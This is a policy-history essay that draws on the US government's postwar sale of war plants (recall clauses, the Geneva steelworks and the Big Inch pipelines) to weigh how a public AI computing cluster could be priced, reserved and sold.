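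In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in both government supercomputing and the AI industry, calls staffing the biggest obstacle. The report Lockwood critiques assumed that the government could hire "mission-driven" experts cheaply. Lockwood replies that people with these skills will leave for industry unless the government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people. Lockwood also says the report overlooked the Energy Department's national laboratories, where contractors such as UT-Battelle have run large public computers for decades, and the open-source software on which much of AI already depends.

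Lockwood's criticism about staffing is persuasive, but it applies most strongly to the idea that civil servants should run everything from chips to applications. It is a weaker objection to public ownership with a contractor in charge, the arrangement Lockwood praises at the laboratories. A government that kept an emergency cluster could also keep the operator and its engineers.

Lockwood asks when a major technology firm has ever withheld critical services from the government over politics. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage. Google did not cut off a service in use, so the example falls short of the risk described in the report, but it shows that a government cannot count on a company to sign the next contract.

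A government that kept a cluster would also have to keep buying chips for it. For example, a $1 billion cluster of 20,000 chips that lasts five years would cost $200 million a year to replace. If customers rented 70 percent of its hours at $2 per chip-hour, it would take in about $245 million a year. If running costs took 40 percent of that, about $147 million would be left, $53 million short of the replacement cost. With the same usage and running costs, the price would have to be about $2.43 to cover replacement. A public owner could charge that price and make no profit, but if the market price were lower, it would need money from Congress every year.

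Chip factories may suit public ownership better. Their buildings last for decades, and older production lines keep making chips for cars and weapons long after the newest AI chips have moved to newer lines. Dodge and Sitaraman report that Trump administration officials have floated using money from trade deals to build government-owned, contractor-operated semiconductor plants. If a blockade of Taiwan forced Washington to pay for chip plants, private owners might close them once cheaper Taiwanese chips returned. In 1948, Congress expected the same to happen with synthetic rubber.

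## The case for selling with a right to take the plant back

The armed services did not particularly want to own steelworks in peacetime, but they wanted to be able to take them back in a war. Their joint planning body, the Army-Navy Munitions Board, listed the plants it considered essential to national security and told the War Assets Administration (WAA) to write a recall right into each sale. In this view, a private owner repairs the roof, pays taxes and employs people who know the machinery, and the government pays nothing until it needs the plant.

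The best evidence for selling with a right to take the plant back came from plants that the government had kept. The Army kept its ammunition plants after 1945 but spent little on maintaining them. When the Korean War began in 1950, repairing and restarting 60 of them cost more than $600 million, according to Shiman and Webster, and output took eighteen months to two years to reach a satisfactory level. Many of the government's stored machine tools had sat in damp, unheated buildings, packed in heavy grease that workers could remove only by taking the machines apart. The comparison is a little unfair to public ownership, since hardly anyone would have bought a shell-loading plant, but it clearly shows that the government could own a plant without keeping it ready for use.

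### What the buyer agreed to

Under the national security clause, as the Senate Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments described it in 1948, the buyer could not alter a plant so much that it could no longer do its original job, and ownership would revert to the government in another national emergency.

At least one contract was milder than that. *Fawick Corp. v. United States* (1960) concerned a small aircraft-parts plant in Detroit that the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) had built and a neighboring truck maker later bought. The government kept a "dormant estate" in the plant for twenty years. This property right had no effect until one of the service secretaries activated it, which he could do for up to five years at a time whenever he thought national defense required it.

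He first had to try to give the owner a defense contract. If they could not agree within fifteen days, he could order the owner to clear the building in at most 120 days. The government would pay rent at no more than the normal rate, the cost of removing and reinstalling the owner's machinery, and compensation for unfinished work, but not lost profits. The owner kept title throughout, so this was closer to a compulsory lease than to a reversion.

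Until then, the owner could not make structural changes that reduced the plant's capacity, unless it could undo them within 120 days or offer equivalent capacity elsewhere. (Steinmeyer gives 30 days as the general rule for reconversion, but Shiman and Webster also give 120.) The government could inspect the plant, and if the owner neglected it, the government could enter, make the repairs and bill the owner.

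The parties recorded the contract in the county land register, so the dormant estate bound later owners too. Buyers with no role in war production were also subject to such terms. According to District Judge Perry, the National Tea Company, a grocery chain, accepted a twenty-year dormant estate in a surplus plant it bought for $4 million in August 1949.

A serious weakness of the Detroit clause was that it preserved only an empty building, although the contract's stated aim was to preserve "potential productive capacity". During the war the plant had held several million dollars' worth of machines, but the government removed them all before the truck maker moved in.

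### What the right cost

The Munitions Board apparently could not legally insist on the clause until Congress passed Public Law 364 in August 1947. The Senate committee did not object to the principle, but the WAA did, because the clause limited what buyers could do with a plant, lowered the sale price and made plants harder to sell.

White reports that by the end of September 1947 the WAA had sold industrial property valued at $1.6 billion, and that the government kept the right to take back $350 million of it. Two oil pipelines, the Big Inch and the Little Big Inch, probably account for more than $140 million of that $350 million. If so, the right covered only about a seventh of the other property sold.

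The pipelines are also the best evidence on price. The government had built them from Texas to the East Coast when German submarines were sinking oil tankers. In June 1946 the WAA invited bids on the condition that the buyer use them only for petroleum. By Steinmeyer's account, the best bid with adequate financing was $66 million for the pair, and the WAA rejected all sixteen bids. In early 1947 it tried again and let buyers carry oil, natural gas or both, as long as the government could reclaim the lines in an emergency and return them to petroleum service within ninety days. The Texas Eastern Transmission Corporation bid $143,127,000, close to what the lines had cost.

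The two rounds of bidding suggest that dictating a plant's peacetime use costs far more than reserving a right to recall it. They don't show what the recall right cost, because nobody bid for the lines without it. The WAA's financing rules may also explain part of the gap between the rounds, since a Dallas bidder offered $127 million in the first round but could not show that he had the money.

In Detroit, government appraisers valued the plant at $383,276 without the clause and $344,948 with it, a difference of 10 percent. The truck maker paid $300,000 and used the buildings to store and ship spare parts. It did not find the clause a burden, though its managers knew they could not install heavy presses that needed new foundations. A buyer who wanted to rebuild a plant for a different product would presumably have demanded a much larger discount.

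A one-time discount of 10 percent on the sale looks cheap compared with upkeep. Maintaining the idle magnesium plant at Henderson cost about 1.7 percent of its construction cost every year. At that rate, six years of upkeep would cost more than the discount, and the Detroit clause ran for twenty years.

Public Law 364 also gave the services a reason to ask only for what they needed. Until then, they could ask for the recall clause without giving anything up. Under the law, 178 plants could be sold only to buyers who accepted recall. If the WAA could not find a buyer after a reasonable time, it could ask the services to relax the terms, and if they refused, they had to take the plant back.

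### The tagged machine tools

The services also wanted machine tools, the lathes, presses and milling machines that shape metal. A shortage of them had held up war production until 1943, and even the outdated tools the Army had stored after 1918 had proved useful for training workers.

In November 1946 the director of war mobilization allowed officers to reserve surplus tools for standby use, which they had already been doing for some time without formal authority. They could not reserve tools that civilian industry was short of, or tools that a surplus plant needed in order to be sold as a working unit. Teams then went through the stocks in Chicago, Detroit and Linden, New Jersey, and tagged the best tools regardless of those limits. The WAA would not sell anything until the teams had chosen. Its senior officials told the Senate committee that any genuine buyer could still have a tagged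 tool, but the lower ranks of the services and many WAA field staff believed that tagged tools were off the market.

In March 1947 the WAA advertised a first-come, first-served sale at the engine plant in Lockland, Ohio, that Curtiss-Wright had refused to build with a government loan in 1940. More than 100 buyers lined up overnight. An hour into the sale, after about $3 million worth of tools had gone, the staff announced that Washington had called it off. The Air Forces had earmarked many of the tools without authority. A WAA official who had nothing to do with machine tools had stopped the sale, overruling a colleague's decision to sell the tools.

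A reserve of AI chips could stall sales in the same way, and chips lose value much faster than machine tools. The services would do better to say what they want before the sale opens and to pay for it.

### The freeze of April 1948

By March 1, 1948, the WAA had disposed of 770 of the 1,257 war plants that agencies had declared surplus, and President Truman was asking Congress to close the agency by the end of June. On March 20, Representative Lyndon Johnson of Texas asked him to stop selling plants until the government had assessed the world situation. Truman replied that the national security clause had dealt with the problem, and Johnson told him he was wrong. After the two met at the White House on April 6, Truman ordered a thirty-day freeze on the disposal of every remaining plant not already subject to the clause.

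Steinmeyer reports that the services used the month to review about 230 plants, and that in May the Munitions Board placed 114 more under the clause. The clause could not cover plants that the government had already sold outright. Some of the officials who sold them in 1946 had reason to think the emergency was over, but less than two years later the government wanted a claim on similar plants.

In July 1948 the U.S. Congress replaced the 1947 provision with the *National Industrial Reserve Act of 1948*. The secretary of defense now chose the plants and wrote the clause, which was meant to "guarantee the availability" of the property whenever he judged it necessary for defense. The Act limited the reserve to the minimum the country would need immediately in an emergency, and up to fifteen civilian experts were to review every year whether each property should stay in the reserve.

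Under the Act, a plant that the clause had made unsaleable now went free of charge to the Federal Works Agency, a civilian department, unless the secretary relaxed the terms enough for someone to buy it. The services could therefore insist on strict terms and leave another agency to pay for the upkeep. By the end of March 1949, the WAA had sold 100 of the restricted plants, leased 38 and transferred 30 as unsaleable. It still had 41.

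The 1948 Act, like the 1944 reporting rule, excluded plants that were an integral part of a private contractor's works. A public cluster inside a cloud company's datacenter would raise the same difficulty.

Congress rewrote the Act in 1973, according to notes in the U.S. Code. In 1977 the Defense Department still had 131 industrial facilities, 80 of them run by contractors. *Maintaining Excess Capacity in DOD Industrial Reserve Facilities Costs the Government Millions*, a 1978 audit, put the yearly cost of their unused capacity in the millions of dollars. The current version of the Act, as FindLaw prints it, lets the secretary of defense choose industrial plants, machine tools and "other industrial manufacturing equipment" for a reserve. A chip factory would plainly qualify, but a datacenter probably would not because it doesn't manufacture anything.

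### What ends an emergency in law

The Second World War had several legal end dates in the United States. Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on December 31, 1946, more than a year after Japan surrendered, and the Surplus Property Act was to expire three years after that date. In July 1947 Congress repealed a wartime suspension of the antitrust laws, while a related provision lapsed because the War Production Board no longer existed, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix—War and National Defense* (1958). The state of war with Germany lasted until 1951 and with Japan until 1952. By then Truman had declared a new emergency over the Korean War, and that emergency remained in force until 1978.

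A government that promises to sell its AI compute "when the emergency ends" would have to define that end. A war or blockade might end with a treaty, but an emergency that began because a rival country was close to overtaking American AI probably would not, since the rival would keep building better models. Under current law, a national emergency ends when the president or Congress ends it, or when the president doesn't renew it after a year, whether or not the danger has passed.

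The 1948 Act suggests a way around this. Its reviewers had to decide only whether the country still needed a particular plant, not whether the Cold War was over. Reviewers of an AI cluster could ask whether, over the past year, the government had been able to buy the computing it needed without using emergency powers. If it had, the cluster would go on sale.

The recall right also needs its own ending. In September 1954 the Defense Department dropped the Detroit plant from the reserve. When the owner asked for a release from the clause the following year, the government wanted about $20,000. That was the roughly $30,000 by which the clause had lowered the plant's value, minus a share for the seven years that had passed.

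The owner refused to pay anything. It was already in a lawsuit with the buyer of its truck business, who had backed out of buying the plant when the government's consent to the resale arrived a few days late. The owner settled that suit and then claimed about $100,000 from the government. Whitaker rejected the claim because the government had kept the dormant estate when it sold the plant and could charge for giving it up. That seems right, since the original buyer had paid a lower price for a restricted plant. But the contract didn't set the price of a release, and a sentence giving the formula would have avoided much of the argument.

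### Taking back a datacenter

A twenty-year right to recall a set of AI chips would be worth almost nothing after the first five years. A right to recall the building, with its power and cooling, could be valuable for decades if the owner had to keep the grid connection. The clause should let the owner replace chips freely, and it should measure capacity in megawatts or computing speed. The 1953 law for selling the synthetic rubber plants took a similar approach. According to the U.S. Code, its ten-year clause accepted equivalent capacity in place of the original plant.

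The government might not need to take possession of a datacenter. The operator can move a customer's jobs off the machines and start the government's within hours, whereas clearing a factory and refitting it for war work took months. A closer precedent is Westinghouse's promise after the war to leave only 10 percent of its Essington turbine works, near Philadelphia, on civilian production if the country mobilized. The government got a claim on the output, and the company's own people would go on running the plant.

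A similar promise for AI compute would probably cost little. Suppose a cluster earns $245 million a year, and the government may take all of its hours for three months at the price other customers pay. Suppose also that breaking contracts with those customers would cost the owner half of a quarter's revenue, or about $31 million. With a 5 percent chance of a recall in any year, the expected cost would be about $1.5 million a year, or 0.6 percent of revenue. An owner who feared losing its largest customers for good would want more compensation than that.

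The government can take back a datacenter because it stays where it is. If the sale also included model weights, the buyer could have copied them long before the government asked for them back, and recalling them would not remove those copies.

### Controls that follow a chip

The land register made the Detroit clause binding on every later owner. Chips have no such register, and they are easy to move. Even machines that the government owned, in buildings it knew, were hard to track. The Senate committee found that the operator of the Vickers plant in Detroit had moved equipment out, and that $174,000 worth of property was missing or damaged when officials finally took an inventory. The government's ability to take back a sold chip therefore depends partly on laws that apply to whoever has it.

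Export licensing is the most established of these. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and the rules also cover resale from a third country. The underlying statute is permanent, but each administration can change the rules. The Biden administration issued limits on chip exports to most of the world in January 2025, and the Trump administration withdrew them that May, before they took effect. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. If a government sold a public cluster and relied on export rules to keep it in the country, a later government could loosen those rules.

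Smugglers also get around the rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Members of the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that apparently did not exist. At around $30,000 a chip, that is more than 5,000 chips, about as many as Britain's Isambard-AI has. Cases like this give only a minimum for the amount smuggled, because nobody knows how many shipments go undetected.

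Location verification would make it easier to notice a missing chip. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A chip in southern China could not reply to a server in Virginia in less than about 130 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little because the network may be congested, and a chip that stops replying might be broken, switched off or stolen.

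The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for chips under export control. At the start of 2026 it was not yet law, and Nvidia's own location software was optional for customers. The government could make location checks a condition of selling its own chips without waiting for Congress. It could also require its consent to any resale, as it did in Detroit.

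Limits on foreign owners also rest on a permanent statute. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. It can impose conditions, and the president can block a purchase or order the buyer to sell. This would probably cover a foreign company that bought a datacenter business. It would not cover a foreign customer who rented the same chips over the internet, and export rules have mostly not covered such rentals either. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring this remote access under export control.

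In a crisis, the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its orders ahead of other customers'. Bell explains in *Defense Production Act 1950 2020* that the act originally also let the president requisition equipment and supplies, but that it needed regular renewal and Congress was already narrowing it during the Korean War. The power to requisition lapsed in 1953. The power to set priorities lasts only as long as Congress keeps extending it, whereas a recall right in a deed of sale lasts for the term written in the deed.

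In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Two of the companies whose mills he took, U.S. Steel and Republic, had bought government steel plants in 1946. A clause like the one in Detroit would have given him a contractual right to use those plants, though not the companies' other mills.

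## What price the public should get

The government had to decide how much to accept for each war plant it sold. Time reported that Jesse Jones, the head of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), told New York businessmen during the war to "recognize the taxpayer's investments" and not to expect too many bargains. Time also warned that too low a price would cheat the public and might ruin competitors, while too high a price would leave factories idle just as people needed work.

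Congress asked for "fair value" without defining it. Officials and bidders could choose among four ways to measure it, and the results for the same plant could differ by a factor of five.

### Four ways to value a plant

- Acquisition cost is what the government originally paid.
- Depreciated replacement cost is what the same plant would cost to build now, less an allowance for age and wear.
- Value in peacetime use is what a buyer could expect to earn from the plant, minus the cost of converting it.
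- The best credible bid is the highest offer from someone who can show that they will pay, with a deduction for money that arrives late.

Acquisition cost is the easiest measure to look up, where records exist, but the least useful for judging what a plant is worth. The War Assets Administration (WAA) kept everything on its books at cost, so a truck bought for $3,000 was still listed at $3,000 when it was five years old and worth $200. The figure's one merit is that nobody with a stake in the sale can easily adjust it.

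Replacement cost sets an upper limit on the price, because a buyer who could build the same plant new for $50 million would not pay more for an old one, except to get it sooner. Value in peacetime use is the most a particular buyer should pay, but in 1946 it was mostly guesswork, which is why Attorney General Biddle had wanted to lease the plants first and set prices based on their profits.

Bidding replaces the guesswork with actual offers, but a bidder offers only enough to beat the others. If there is only one serious bidder, its bid can be far below what the plant is worth to it. A seller that wanted only money should therefore take the best credible bid unless it could get more by leasing the plant or asking for bids again.

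### What the plants brought

By March 1, 1948, according to the Senate Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments, the government had sold 770 plants. They had cost $2.70 billion and brought in $1.07 billion, or 39 percent of their cost. These totals include the sold portions of 92 other plants. Another 487 plants, which had cost $2.83 billion, were still unsold.

The 39 percent overstates the program's return, partly because it leaves out the expense of selling. The disposal agencies spent about 15 cents on salaries and other expenses for every dollar they brought in from domestic surplus of all kinds. If selling the plants took the same share of proceeds, the government kept about 34 percent of cost. The share for plants was probably smaller, because a few big contracts need fewer clerks than millions of small sales.

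The unsold plants were also harder to sell. They had cost an average of $5.8 million each, compared with $3.5 million for the others. If they had eventually sold for 10 percent of cost, the overall recovery rate would have been about 24 percent. In the first quarter of 1946 the WAA recovered 54 percent of cost, but it warned Congress at the time that buyers were taking the best plants first.

The rate varied widely from plant to plant. In that first quarter, Goodyear paid 71 percent of cost for a plant in Topeka, Kansas, and the drug company Pfizer paid 17 percent for one in Groton, Connecticut. Later sales extended the range in both directions.

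| Plant | Buyer | Cost | Price | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant, Velasco, Texas | Dow | $17.0 million | $14.5 million | 85% |
| Topeka, Kansas | Goodyear | $8.0 million | $5.7 million | 71% |
| Magnesium plant, Velasco, Texas | Dow | $30.4 million | $20.1 million | 66% |
| Steel plant, Chicago | Republic | $91.1 million | $35.0 million | 38% |
| Aircraft plant, Long Beach, California | Douglas | $11.6 million | $3.7 million | 32% |
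| Geneva steelworks, Utah | U.S. Steel | $200.6 million | $40.0 million | 20% |
| Groton, Connecticut | Pfizer | $5.3 million | $0.9 million | 17% |
| A site not named in the WAA's summary | Ideal Cement | $9.6 million | $1.5 million | 16% |

Canol, an oil pipeline in the Canadian subarctic, sold for the smallest share of its cost. Time's *Facts & Figures* (1947) reported that a dealer in government surplus paid $700,000, sight unseen, for a 577-mile stretch and its equipment. Time compared this with an installed cost of $70 million, but that figure included a refinery that was not part of the sale, so the dealer paid somewhat more than 1 percent of the installed cost of what was sold.

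Much of this spread reflects what the government had built and where. An aircraft factory was worth little in 1946 no matter how skilled the seller, while a modern chemical plant on the Gulf Coast had customers. The recovery rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the WAA did its job.

Making more effort to sell a plant sometimes raised its price. The WAA spent $27,961 advertising a magnesium plant at Velasco, probably the one Dow bought, and critics in Congress complained about the expense. The advertisements drew seven more bids, and the plant sold for several million dollars more than officials had thought possible.

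### What Geneva was worth

The Geneva steelworks was the largest steel mill built during the war and the WAA's most disputed sale. U.S. Steel, which had designed, built and run the plant for the government, offered $40 million for it and $7.5 million for the inventory.

The WAA recorded the plant's cost as $200.6 million. By mid-1946 the government had sold or moved some equipment, reducing the figure to about $191 million. Building the same plant in 1946 would have cost less, an estimated $134 million, because wartime materials had been expensive and the builders had been in a hurry. An allowance for depreciation reduced that estimate to $103.3 million. U.S. Steel's $40 million was 20 percent of the original cost, 30 percent of the replacement cost and 39 percent of the depreciated replacement cost.

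The depreciation looks steep. Geneva opened in December 1944, according to UEN's *Geneva Steel Plant*, so it was about eighteen months old. A steelworks with a twenty-five-year life would lose about 6 percent of its value in that time, but this estimate took off 23 percent. At 6 percent, the plant would have been worth about $126 million. UEN puts the "actual value" at more than $144 million, which is probably too high because it exceeds the estimated price of a new Geneva.

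None of these figures reflects what the plant could do in peacetime. Geneva made heavy steel plate for ships, and the West Coast had stopped building ships on a wartime scale. When U.S. Steel first turned the plant down in 1945, the company's president wrote that the plant would need about $70 million of new facilities, TIME reported. U.S. Steel later spent $75 million converting and enlarging it, according to *Utah's Iron and Steel Industries*.

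If a converted Geneva had been worth the depreciated $103.3 million, a buyer who first had to spend $70 million on it could have paid only $33 million. A buyer who needed only the $18.6 million of conversion work promised in U.S. Steel's bid could have paid about $85 million. The $33 million figure is probably too low, because $70 million of new mills would have made the plant worth more than $103.3 million. The $40 million bid was still toward the bottom of the range, as one would expect from a company with little competition.

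Time's *Big Steel Bids* reported that U.S. Steel also made its bid conditional on cuts in the rail rates for carrying steel from Utah to the coast. Many West Coast businessmen wanted U.S. Steel to win because they thought it had the best chance of getting the railroads to agree. That influence made the plant worth more to U.S. Steel than to anyone else, and the government could have gotten some of the extra value only if another bidder had pushed the price up.

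### The rival bids

The WAA opened seven bids in May 1946. The highest, $302 million from Blue Star Enterprises, turned out to be a mistake. The others would be paid over periods ranging from two years to several decades, so their totals are hard to compare. The table discounts every payment at 4 percent a year, the interest rate in the Defense Plant Corporation's purchase options, and treats installments as paid at the end of each year with no further interest.

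| Bidder | Offer for the plant | Worth in 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | $5 million at transfer, $35 million within two years | $37.4 million |
| Assets Reconstruction Corporation | $38.75 million | $38.75 million |
| Pacific-American Steel and Iron | $40.5 million over twenty years | $27.5 million |
| Riley Steel | $135 million at $12.4 million a year | $107.7 million |
| Judson Warshaw, a consultant | $132 million, half down and half over five years | $124.8 million |
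| Colorado Fuel and Iron | Lease, with an option to buy for at least $80 million | About $18 million if it bought after ten years |

Colorado Fuel's $80 million offer looked twice as good as U.S. Steel's. But the WAA's files show that the government would first have had to spend $47.9 million improving the plant. (Time reported that the company would pay for the improvements itself.) Colorado Fuel would then have paid rent of about $1.5 million a year and bought the plant only if it made a profit. Daley, the WAA official who recommended U.S. Steel's bid, calculated that a fair rent would have been $6.1 million.

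Riley's bid is the main test of the WAA's preference for cash. If its payments added up to $135 million, they would have run for about eleven years and totaled almost three times U.S. Steel's offer. On paper, Riley needed only a 35 percent chance of paying in full to be the better choice, even if the government recovered nothing from a default.

Riley needed to borrow $28.8 million for additions to the plant, and Time reported that the smaller bidders wanted such loans from the RFC. If the RFC had made the loan and lost all of it in a default, the break-even chance would have risen to about 49 percent. That figure ignores that the government would have got the plant back.

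The second problem is more serious. Attorney General Tom Clark expected Geneva to make 600,000 tons of rolled steel a year. Riley's payments would have come to more than $20 a ton, ten times the $2 a ton that Colorado Fuel was offering in rent. Riley was either far more efficient than an established steelmaker or hoping to renegotiate later. Daley found no evidence that Riley had working capital or experience, and he was right to turn it down. He was also right about Warshaw, who would have had to sell stock to raise the money.

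Daley's argument for taking cash is weaker against the last offer. On June 12 Colorado Fuel changed its bid to match everything U.S. Steel had promised, except that it would pay $38 million through a thirty-year mortgage. The company had Rockefeller backing and a good credit rating. If the mortgage carried interest at 4 percent, the payments would have been worth about $46 million to the Treasury, which could borrow long-term at 2.5 percent, before any allowance for default. The WAA's files contain no reply to the offer.

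The WAA had reasons to hurry. Its contract with U.S. Steel to keep the plant on standby ran out on July 12, and it had already accepted U.S. Steel's bid on May 23. But that bid let U.S. Steel defer seven-eighths of the price for up to two years. (It paid the last $35 million in August 1947, a year early.) A few months after accepting the bid, the WAA let Republic pay for its Chicago plant over twenty years. Because the WAA charged no interest, those terms were worth about $25 million, or 28 percent of the plant's cost instead of the 38 percent in the WAA's figures. Since the WAA was willing to wait until the 1960s for Republic's money, it could have taken a week to consider Colorado Fuel's offer.

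### The antitrust clearance

Clark cleared the sale on June 17. In 1945 his predecessor, Biddle, had opposed selling Geneva to U.S. Steel. Clark's antitrust division had advised him in April that a sale to either U.S. Steel or Bethlehem would be "inconsistent with the very clearly stated objectives of the Surplus Property Act". Clark did not publish that advice, and it reached the newspapers only in March 1947.

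Clark's letter to the WAA relied on market shares. With Geneva, U.S. Steel would have 39 percent of steel capacity in the West and 32.7 percent nationally, down from 50.1 percent when it was formed in 1901. The court in the Alcoa case had doubted that a 64 percent share was enough for a monopoly and said 33 percent clearly was not. Clark did not count the Pennsylvania steel capacity that another U.S. Steel subsidiary was buying from the WAA at about the same time.

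The Utah newspaper report *Geneva Steel Plant Goes To U. S. Steel* lists the seven reasons he gave for the sale, including jobs for about 5,000 people and a promise to keep the original facilities in repair for five years. Most of the reasons repeat arguments from Daley's memo recommending the bid. The seventh was that the price was "as nearly as possible, a fair value". The price of $40 million was far below the plant's depreciated cost, so that finding can be right only if fair value means value in peacetime use.

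Clark also described how Colorado Fuel's new offer had stalled. He had told the WAA that he would give his opinion after it dealt with the offer, but the WAA told him that it would not consider any more proposals until it had his opinion. Clark then gave his opinion.

### The pipelines that sold for nearly what they cost

The Big Inch and Little Big Inch pipelines are the usual counterexample to Geneva. The government recovered 98 percent of what it had spent on them. Texas Eastern's winning bid in February 1947 was $143,127,000. Time's *Surplus Property a Deal for the Inches* put that at $2.7 million below the government's cost, and the historians Joseph Pratt and Christopher Castaneda, quoted in the online appendices to *Edison to Enron*, put it at $2.5 million below. These figures do not support the biographer Robert Caro's claim that the buyers, who were friends of Lyndon Johnson, got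 the pipelines for "a fraction" of what they had cost.

The government also received the money. TIME reported a final check for $143,027,000, which is within $100,000 of the bid.

But consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 1943, when most of the construction took place, and early 1947. In 1943 dollars, the sale recovered about 79 percent of cost, still one of the best results for any large war plant.

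The sale nearly went through for much less. In November 1946, according to Time's *Big Inch Big Blunder*, everyone in Washington expected the WAA's head, Robert Littlejohn, to accept $110 million from a company called Big Inch Oil. He rejected every bid instead, because none guaranteed what he considered a fair price, $113.7 million. The bidders thought this the biggest of the agency's blunders. Three months later the winning bid was $33 million higher. (The figure of $66 million for the best adequately financed bid of the first round probably reflects a stricter view of which bidders had their money.)

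Most of the increase came from dropping the oil-only condition. The first bidders had offered to carry either oil or gas, and the armed forces had already told the WAA that either was acceptable. The agency could therefore have got the higher bids the first time if it had made the terms clear.

Competition also raised the price. Ten bidders took part in the second round. Texas Eastern bid over $12 million more than the runner-up, and Tennessee Gas came third with $123.7 million. None of them owned the land and works around the pipelines, as U.S. Steel's subsidiary did in Pennsylvania, so any of them could have run the lines. Converting the lines to gas was also fairly cheap. Texas Eastern expected to spend $38 million to $61 million on compressors and connections, and gas could flow under its own pressure before that work was finished. The company even agreed to keep the lines convertible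 to oil, the kind of condition that lowered the price of one Detroit plant by about a tenth.

Time later reported that Texas Eastern's founders had started with $150,000 of their own money in stock and that the company had grown to be worth $581 million. This doesn't prove that the pipelines sold too cheaply, because the $581 million includes everything the company had borrowed and built since, and nobody else had been willing to pay even $132 million in 1947.

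Bidders also need to know what they are buying. At Kingman Field in Arizona, the WAA sold 5,443 warplanes for scrap. The planes had cost $1.16 billion and sold for $2.78 million. The buyer then found 38 extra planes and about 3 million gallons of aviation gasoline in the tanks, and the WAA let the buyer keep both. Losing bidders told the Senate committee that they had assumed the fuel was not for sale. At ten cents a gallon, the fuel would have been worth more than a tenth of the sale price.

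### How fast accelerator chips lose value

No government has sold a large cluster of AI chips, so the nearest evidence is the private market in used and rented ones. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (Standard Mobile Company, 2026) reports that Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, sold for $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023 and for $2,800 to $4,500 used in April 2026. The midpoints imply a loss of 71 percent in about three years, or a third of the remaining value each year, though the price ranges allow for annual losses of 23 to 43 percent. These are rough numbers, because Standard Mobile deals in used equipment and gives no sales records.

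Rents have held up much better. The H100, which dates from 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in September 2026, up 22 percent in a month, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, which uses the price index of Ornn, a trading platform for computing time. Customers who could not get enough of the newest chips were renting older ones. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that some A100s have renters until 2029, nine years after the chip came out, and cites a power shortage as one of the reasons.

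Both sets of figures can be right. A used chip earns nothing until its owner finds a building, cooling and a power connection, which are all scarce, while a chip already running in a datacenter comes with all three. A government would probably get much more for a cluster sold in place than for the same chips sold without the site, although part of the difference would be the price of the site.

People disagree about how long the high rents will last. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that technology companies were inflating their profits by overstating how long chips last. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for older chips should continue because they can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, at low cost. Ornn earns money from trading and price data and has an interest in chips holding their value. The high rents in 2026 come from a shortage.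 If the government had caused much of that shortage by buying chips for an emergency, rents might fall just as it started to sell.

The four yardsticks work differently for chips than for steelworks. Acquisition cost is even less useful, because chips lose value faster. Replacement cost has to mean the cost of buying the same amount of computing, not the same chip. In September 2026 the newer B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, about as much as two H100s. A buyer should still pay less for two H100s than for one new B200, because the older pair uses more electricity and has fewer years left.

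Value in use is easier to estimate than it was for Geneva, because the market sets rents every day, but the estimate depends on which prices are used. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For 100,000 chips rented 70 percent of the time, the difference is about $480 million a year. A government setting a minimum price should use the index of actual rentals.

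SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported in July on a new exchange for used chips, but a large public cluster might be too big for it to handle. Standard Mobile estimates that all the business GPUs displaced by upgrades in 2025 and 2026 are worth $4.2 billion on the used market. A government with several times that to sell would have to find buyers for whole clusters or sell the chips gradually.

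### What a year of delay would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that a public cluster could earn $4 billion in rent after running costs in its first year, that this net rent falls by 30 percent each year, and that the chips are worthless after four years. A buyer who wants a 10 percent return discounts each year's net rent at 10 percent a year.

| Year | Net rent | Worth to a buyer today | Worth to a buyer one year later |
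|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 billion | $3.64 billion | Lost |
| 2 | $2.80 billion | $2.31 billion | $2.55 billion |
| 3 | $1.96 billion | $1.47 billion | $1.62 billion |
| 4 | $1.37 billion | $0.94 billion | $1.03 billion |
| Total | $10.13 billion | $8.36 billion | $5.20 billion |

The government can expect about $8.4 billion if it sells the cluster at once, and about $5.2 billion, or 38 percent less, if the cluster sits idle for a year before the sale. A steelworks with a twenty-five-year life would lose about 4 percent of its value in the same year.

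The result depends on how fast rents fall. If they fell by only 15 percent a year and the chips lasted six years, as the long A100 contracts suggest they might, the cluster would be worth $12.6 billion immediately and $9.9 billion after an idle year, a loss of 22 percent. That loss would still outweigh most of what a government could gain from a second round of bidding. Littlejohn's second round raised the price of the pipelines by 30 percent in three months, but pipelines last much longer than chips.

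The loss comes from leaving the chips idle, so the government could avoid most of it by renting them out while it arranged the sale. In the first example, it would collect $4 billion during the year and then sell for $5.2 billion. The WAA did this with the pipelines, which it leased to Tennessee Gas during a coal strike in December 1946. Tennessee Gas then lost the auction, so a temporary tenant does not always become the owner. To avoid favoring the tenant, a government could end the lease on the day of the sale and give the tenant no right to match other bids.

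## Whether the sales concentrated industry

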